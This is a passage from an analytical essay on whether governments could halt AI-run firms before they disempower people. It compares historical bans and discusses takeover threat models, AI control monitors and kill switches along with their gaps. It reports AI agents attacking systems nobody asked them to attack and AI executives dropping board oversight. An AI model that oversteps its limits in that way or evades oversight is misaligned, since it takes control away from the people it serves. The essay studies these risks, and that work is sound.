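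AI Impacts attributes much of this caution to the incentives of regulators and ethics boards, who take the blame if they approve something that goes wrong but rarely for the people who die while they wait. This makes them a strong brake even when enormous sums are at stake.

The estimates of what the world gave up may exaggerate the temptation, however. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, calls this the biggest reason to doubt the three cases. Gains are much easier to turn down when they would have gone mostly to other people. Pfizer would not obviously have earned more by selling its vaccine two months earlier, since the demand would still have been there later. Much of the benefit of nuclear power is cleaner air, which utilities cannot charge for. Geoengineering might be worth trillions of dollars to the world, but a single large country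 would gain only around $10 billion a year.

The older halts are better evidence on this point because slave owners and the makers of lead additives kept their profits for themselves and knew exactly what they stood to lose, yet still failed to prevent the halts.

### How long restraint can last

Katja Grace, also of AI Impacts, argues in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that restraint is common. She lists valuable technologies that people have held back over safety or ethics, including gene drives, human cloning, fracking and the genetic modification of people. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early genetic engineers organized a moratorium on their own experiments.

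Grace also points out that progress can be slow even when nobody opposes it. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but no one made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. She concludes that economic forces are weaker than people think. The list is uneven, as she partly admits. Some countries frack a great deal, and she wonders whether chemical and biological weapons are useful.

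Jeffrey Heninger, who carried out the three AI Impacts studies, disputes the idea that a long ban would require a worldwide police state in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* (2023). He notes that in 1973 the US government expected nuclear reactors to supply 55.8% of the country's electricity by 2000, but their share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. Ordinary regulators held back nuclear power while the rest of the economy kept growing.

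He also thinks that research rarely moves abroad, because it depends on a few cities with the right people, money and laws, which are hard to rebuild elsewhere. Copying a finished technology is much easier. His evidence covers pauses of about 50 years. To last longer, he argues, an institution has to convince the next generation that it is worth keeping, and several countries' nuclear bans are now failing to do so.

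One reader objected that Heninger had left out the bans that failed, and suggested that these tend to involve things people can do cheaply and without being noticed. Whiskey and small Bitcoin mines fit that description. The American example is also limited because regulators stopped new reactors from being built, but the old ones kept running and selling power.

### Why it is easier not to start

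An industry that does not yet exist has no workers to lay off or customers to disappoint, which made Austria's unopened plant at Zwentendorf easier to give up than a working one. A few determined people can also have more influence before an industry is established. Small campaign groups blocked the geoengineering experiments, whereas a national movement took decades to close Germany's reactors.

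Falling costs make a technology harder to ban the longer it is produced. A new technology usually gets cheaper by about the same fraction each time the total amount produced doubles. If the fraction is 20%, a product that starts at $100 costs $33 after five doublings. Few people will fight a ban on the $100 product, but after five doublings millions of customers may have come to rely on the lower price. Nuclear reactors followed this pattern until about 1970, when stricter rules and public opposition began to push their costs up.

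Early restraint can also sustain itself. Opponents of geoengineering experiments argue that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but nobody can show that without experiments. Such restraint may still be fragile, because people would have little to rebuild if they changed their minds. The Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) notes that people increasingly present the technology as a possible emergency remedy for climate change.

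### Nuclear weapons or fossil fuels

Writers comparing stories of AI takeover have used two analogies for how governments treat something both useful and extremely dangerous. The hopeful one is nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war since 1945, although they might have brought a temporary advantage in several wars. Most of the more than 30 countries that considered or started a weapons programme gave it up. The gloomy one is fossil fuels, which the world kept burning after scientists warned about the climate in the 1960s.

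The two differ mainly in how soon the harm comes and whom it hits. A leader who orders a nuclear strike on another nuclear power can expect missiles in return within the hour, and knows from Hiroshima what they would do. A government that approves a coal mine collects the taxes this year, while the damage to the climate builds up over decades and falls mostly on other countries.

Governments mostly acted faster when the harm was immediate, visible and fell on their own citizens. They closed businesses within weeks when Covid-19 was killing people at home, but took decades to act on lead, which did its damage slowly and out of sight. British abolition was an exception. Parliament ended slavery even though the people it harmed lived thousands of miles away and had no vote, and the profits came home to Britain.

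Countries' restraint in using nuclear weapons is also a limited precedent for closing an industry. The countries that held back kept their weapons, and no company had to give up a profitable business as a result.

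## Whether the same conditions would hold for AI-run firms

History gives people who doubt the no-intervention premise an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Societies have halted entrenched industries, including some whose owners fought hard to keep them.
2. They managed it when somebody could find the producers and make them stop, when people could still get what they needed to live, and when the losers had been paid off, beaten or were too scattered to resist.
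3. Those conditions would hold for AI-run firms at a time when stopping them would still prevent the harm.
4. So society would probably stop AI-run firms in time, and the no-intervention premise is probably false.

The first premise is safe to accept, and the second is a reasonable inference from a small and selective set of cases. The argument also assumes that somebody wants to stop the firms, but a government that could close an industry may prefer to tax it. Most of the disagreement is about the third premise, and it began in the comments under Critch's 2021 post.

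### Shulman, Christiano and Critch

Carl Shulman thought the major powers would step in. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China had about two-fifths of the world economy and a larger share of AI and computing. These governments regulate companies, and invade small countries, for reasons much less serious than human extinction. If their AI advisers were honest enough not to lie about a coming disaster, they would tell national leaders that unregulated AI was going to kill everyone, including the leaders. The governments could strike a bargain because so few of them would have to agree, and they could accept a large economic loss and still stay ahead of everybody else. Shulman thought a handful of governments would no longer be enough, however, if AI let tiny firms or countries match the superpowers before the superpowers could prevent it.

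Critch replied that leaders might never reach a moment that called for a joint response. He imagined two rival cultures that both want to preserve human values. A group that cares more about efficient business emerges in one of them, and its companies do a little better than the rest. The change is too small for the two cultures' leaders to meet about it. By the time the group's culture is clearly ahead, its leaders have little power to restrain the group, and the other culture copies it to keep up. Critch put the chance of a race like this ending in extinction this century at 10% or more.

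Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that ruthless companies would pull ahead fast enough to matter. Suppose investors on average save 99% of their income, while one who also spends money on people saves 95%. Christiano reckoned that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the second investor's share of it would have fallen by about half. If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the fall is smaller still:

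10,000^(0.95 ÷ 0.99) ≈ 6,900

The generous investor's wealth grows 6,900-fold while the economy grows 10,000-fold, so the investor ends up with 69% of their original share of the economy. Christiano thought that keeping people safe at their present standard of living would cost very little in an economy that size. If he is right, a law requiring companies to leave enough water and farmland for people would be cheap to obey, as replacing the CFCs in refrigerators was. Governments might then not need to close any companies.

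Critch thought the advantage of ignoring people would be larger in the early years, while companies were racing to automate. In his account, a board lets its AI chief executive stop holding check-in meetings because they slow the company down. Every board would prefer that all boards keep the meetings, but none will keep them if the others don't. Christiano answered that an AI which drifts further from what the board wants whenever the board stops watching is badly aligned, which is what alignment researchers are trying to prevent.

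Shulman and Christiano therefore rely on AI systems doing what their owners want and telling them the truth. Critch thinks people could lose control even if each system were fairly obedient, and the three did not settle the disagreement.

Honest advice has often not been enough to halt an industry. Scientific advisers warned President Johnson about carbon dioxide in 1965, and Alice Hamilton warned GM about lead in 1925. Shulman expected leaders to treat AI more like nuclear war than like climate change, because their own lives would be at stake. But in the production web scenario, people die after years of dwindling farmland and water, so the danger would look like climate change until near the end, when a shutdown would do the most damage.

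### Early and late

Whether the third premise holds depends on when a government acts. The early stage is roughly the situation in late 2026. People still run nearly all companies, a few developers make the leading AI models, and the models run in known data centres. Most of the conditions for a halt are in place, but there is little visible harm. At the late stage, when AI-run firms supply each other and provide most people's food, water and housing, the harm is plain but most of those conditions have gone.

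### Warnings without victims

The first of the seven questions is whether anyone has shown the harm. There are many warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He was also worried by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. The attack hurt no one, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

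This is a warning about AI systems that escape control and attack things. The companies in Critch's production web harm people slowly and less dramatically. Nobody has shown that real AI-run firms do this, since only a few tiny ones exist. Counting from his post, the lag is already five years.

A lag of 16 years, as with CFCs, would be too long if AI-run firms became indispensable within ten. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Davenport, in *Three Approaches to Slowing AI Down*, cites a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, in which 70% of AI experts thought a major accident was the most likely trigger for change. Germany's reaction to the Fukushima nuclear accident fits that expectation, though nuclear power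 may have been the wrong industry to stop.

At the late stage, anyone could measure falling water tables and rising food prices, but the usual economic statistics might still look excellent. Kulveit and colleagues describe a period of "relative disempowerment", in which people may be richer than ever while their share of the economy, and their say in it, keeps shrinking. A finance minister who looked only at growth would see no reason to intervene.

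### What it would cost to do without them

So far, few people depend on AI for anything they could not get another way. When the US government took Fable 5 offline, its users still had an older model. Davenport reports that many businesses find the benefits of AI hard to measure, and cites an EY survey in which 82% of respondents were already curbing heavy use or looking for cheaper models. Society would lose even less from a ban on AI-run firms than from a ban on AI tools, because companies with human managers could supply everything the AI-run ones now sell.

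The cost of the earlier halts was measured as the output that nobody replaces plus the cost of changing over. The same measure shows how quickly this could change. The figures in this table are invented for illustration. Every column is a percentage, and the last three are percentages of a country's yearly output.

| AI-run firms' share of output | Share of their output that others replace | Output lost for good | Cost of changing over | Total cost per year |
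|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 30 | 50 | 15 | 3 | 18 |
| 60 | 20 | 48 | 5 | 53 |

The first total is a little below the highest estimate of what Britain gave up each year to end slavery and the slave trade. The second is more than six times the fall in world output in 2020. A country that lost 53% of its output probably could not feed everyone.

Between the first row and the last, the AI-run sector grows twelvefold, but the cost of closing it grows about thirty-five-fold. The difference comes from the share of the sector's output that others could replace (second column) and the cost of changing over. If others could still replace 90% of what the AI-run firms made, closing a sector with 60% of output would cost 11% of output, with 6% from lost production and 5% from changing over. That would be a severe depression, but people could live through it.

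Whether a country could halt AI-run firms may depend less on the size of the sector than on whether anyone else can still do its work. A country has some control over that, since it could keep human-run farms and waterworks going even if they cost more. An industry's share of output is a poor guide to whether it needs this protection. Farming is only about 1% of American output, so AI-run firms could take over the entire food supply and still look like a minor part of the economy.

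Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls the gradual version of the problem "slow capture". Over some years, people come to depend on AI in critical sectors, lose the skills to do the work themselves and let their oversight lapse. Shutting down power and other critical infrastructure then could disrupt medical care, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher wants governments to prepare food supplies, medicine supply chains and backup power, partly because officials will be more willing to order a shutdown if they expect it to be survivable.

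### Companies that ask for limits

Part of the AI industry already says it wants rules. On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Leading companies made further proposals on 30 November, according to VandeHei and Allen (2026) in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*. Amodei suggested that Congress require risk assessments and independent audits, and make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence.

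DuPont also came to support limits on its own product, but it had a more expensive chemical to sell once CFCs were gone. The AI companies have no substitute for AI. They want to keep selling it and develop it more slowly, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Unlike DuPont, for which CFCs were a small part of the business, Anthropic sells little besides AI. It would probably resist a ban on AI-run firms, which would be some of its best customers.

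The calls for limits have also drawn the same suspicion that DuPont faced. David Sacks, the presidential adviser who had criticized Anthropic in June, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that only large companies can afford to follow. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow and was about to sell shares to the public.

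Even if large AI developers support rules in order to gain an advantage over smaller competitors, the rules might still work. DuPont and the best-equipped oil refiners expected to gain such an advantage from rules they backed, and those rules protected the ozone layer and reduced lead in children's blood. The side effects could be worse with AI, though. If the rules left only three or four developers in business, the government would have fewer companies to watch, but those companies would have more money to spend on influencing it.

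Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competitors who agree among themselves to hold back may be breaking it. Critch gave this as one reason the boards failed to strike a bargain. Amodei acknowledged that some kinds of coordination between companies would need government support. The Associated Press reported that within a week of his essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement. DuPont ran less of this risk because governments set the limits on CFCs by treaty.

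The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

At the late stage, few companies in the industry seem likely to want a halt. Those that sell mainly to each other would gain nothing from rules that favour people. Health-care and education businesses would gain, as Critch hopes, if their customers still had money to spend.

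### Orders and off switches

The withdrawal of Fable 5 in June showed that a government can stop a leading AI product in an afternoon if the company cooperates. The technical means of stopping one are weaker if the company or its AI systems do not cooperate. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so no single switch can shut them down, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026).

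OpenAI has an AI monitor that reads its agents' reasoning and alerts staff, who must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company says the monitor would have raised the alarm more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. Anthropic tested its own monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, with ten trials of each. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks in every trial and never caught 20 others. MuleSoft, a part of the software company Salesforce, sells a switch that blocks the credentials an agent needs to do its work. An operator can use it on a single request or an entire company account.

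All these tools are for a company that wants to stop its own agents. In the production web, the owners and customers want the firms to keep running, at least until it is too late. Ordinary legal powers might be more useful against such a firm, because at the early stage it has a bank, a landlord and an electricity supplier that a government can give orders to.

A more drastic idea is to build the switch into the hardware. In 2024 the think tank CNAS proposed AI chips that would stop working without a valid licence. Axios reports that versions of the technology exist but that engineers would have to harden them against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. Countries with access to the chips would also have to make sure that all the most advanced ones included the technology. Gruetzemacher favours circuit breakers, modelled on the rules that halt stock trading when prices crash. Governments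 could install them now, while few businesses would notice, and lose little political support.

By the late stage of Critch's story, regulators can no longer follow the firms' transactions. The government may also run its tax office and courts on the same AI systems, in which case shutting those systems down would also shut down part of the government.

### Who would lose

For now, halting AI-run firms would mostly hurt investors, and a government could afford to compensate some of them. Investors have valued Anthropic at roughly 3% of a year's American output, a smaller share of national output than Britain paid to compensate its slave owners.

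Owners will want compensation for the profits they expect, though, and Karpf notes that Anthropic talks of a potential market of $30 trillion, about as much as the American economy produces in a year. No government could pay that much. German law suggests a cheaper way, since the Constitutional Court let parliament cancel, without compensation, the extra operating years it had granted nuclear reactors. The sooner a government acts, the larger the share of the owners' claim that will be for profits they only hope to make.

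In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) expects employees and suppliers whose income depends on AI to join its owners in a wealthy bloc of "AI-loyalists" with a common interest in expansion. At the late stage, nearly everyone would belong to this bloc in one respect, because they would depend on the firms for food. The government could not fund compensation by then, because it would be closing the firms that paid most of its taxes.

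### Firms in other countries

No treaty binds AI developers abroad, and most of China's Bitcoin miners only had to move their machines to escape the 2021 ban. Amodei wants democratic governments to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can. In a later essay, he welcomes steps by the White House towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline would be closer to the 1985 agreement on ozone research than to the binding limits of 1987. In the survey Davenport cites, 80% of the experts expected regulation to stay fragmented.

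Fragmentation may make it easier for a single country to halt its own AI-run firms. Jedlička expects the United States, China and the European Union to adopt AI at different speeds because their laws and institutions differ so much. A joint order would be harder to agree on, but some countries would remain less dependent on AI than others. Italy could close its reactors partly because it could buy electricity from France, which kept its own. Similarly, a country that closed its AI-run farms might buy food from one that had never automated them. It would lose that option if competition forced the cautious countries to catch up, as Critch expects.

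### When nobody is left to refuse

Many earlier halts depended on people refusing to cooperate. Shoppers turned against CFC spray cans, customers stayed home in 2020, and enslaved people left the plantations.

Employees can also change a company's course by taking unwelcome calculations to their superiors, as two DuPont scientists did in 1986. In an AI-run firm, software would do the calculations and act on them, with no employee to report them to management.

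AI developers still have employees who object. In July 2026, 1,134 people who work at AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked the US government for a way to slow AI down (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). VandeHei and Allen report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones. Anthropic has postponed releases and delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, although nothing shows that it did so because of pressure from staff.

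Talented staff are scarce, which gives them influence even before they are hired. Amodei writes that when recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This works only while companies need to compete for researchers, and AI was already leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development work in August.

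Customers also have power over companies. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so hardly any large company could survive if the public turned against it. Davenport suggests that people who want slower AI development spend less on AI, though he does not advocate a boycott and doubts one would succeed.

A fully automated food company would be almost immune to these pressures. It would have no workers to strike, and its suppliers and the companies that buy most of its output would be automated too. The closest existing example is a Bitcoin mine. Families that boycotted the food company would go hungry. Many would have little money to withhold anyway, because most people earn their money by working and few would have jobs in this economy.

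An automated industry might instead be the easiest of all to halt, if developers built its AI managers to obey lawful orders. Slave owners fought a war to keep slavery, and American bootleggers bribed the police. An obedient AI manager would do neither, and it could close a factory the same day. But owners would have a strong reason to want managers that resisted, and whether AI managers could be trusted to obey is much the same question Christiano and Critch disagreed about.

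More worrying, the government might not order the firms to stop. Kulveit and colleagues trace much of citizens' influence to the state's need for taxpayers, soldiers and officials. A modern economy also needed educated workers, so states built schools and extended political rights. Governments that live on oil revenue have needed their people less and have tended to be less accountable to them. If most tax revenue came from AI-run firms, and AI did the work of officials and soldiers, any government could end up in the same position. It might still hold elections, but it would risk less by ignoring voters.

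Taxing AI-run firms to pay everyone an income, the obvious remedy for lost wages, could make this worse. People would be better off than without the income, but they would depend on the government for their living, and the government would no longer depend on them for its revenue.

The comparison with oil states is imperfect. Norway earns a great deal from oil and is still a democracy, though it was one before it found oil. Democratic institutions may outlast the need that helped create them, at least for a time. British abolition also shows that a state can act for people who have no vote and no power over it. But the British voters and petitioners who demanded abolition had some power over the state, and in a fully automated economy there might be nobody who does.

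Jedlička objects that Kulveit and his co-authors leave out conflict. In their account, each loss of human influence makes the next more likely, and the process meets little resistance. He thinks people would resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and as farm workers did in the 1830s. Many of the workers AI displaces are skilled professionals, who may be better at organizing, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike over its use. He even thinks fear of very advanced AI could cause an upheaval large enough to redirect its development before anyone builds it.

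Jedlička is probably right that people would not stand by quietly. But the textile workers lost after the British government sent thousands of soldiers against them, and the machines stayed. Jedlička warns that a revolt the authorities suppress can strengthen the existing order for decades. He also warns against survivorship bias, since societies' escape from earlier technological traps does not guarantee that they will escape this one.

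The soldiers who faced the textile workers were human and could have disobeyed. Companies compete every day and most armies seldom fight, so companies may well automate their managers before governments automate their troops, although military rivalry gives governments a reason to hurry. There could then be a period when AI-run firms employ almost nobody but the government still relies on human police, soldiers and power-station engineers. Those people could enforce a halt even though nobody inside the firms could refuse to work. A government that wanted to keep that option would have to keep employing them after machines became cheaper.

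A society would also need to know how far AI had taken over the running of firms. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring AI's share of national output, the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems, and how much money those systems spend without supervision. A sharp rise in unsupervised spending would be a sign that companies were removing the managers who could still say no.
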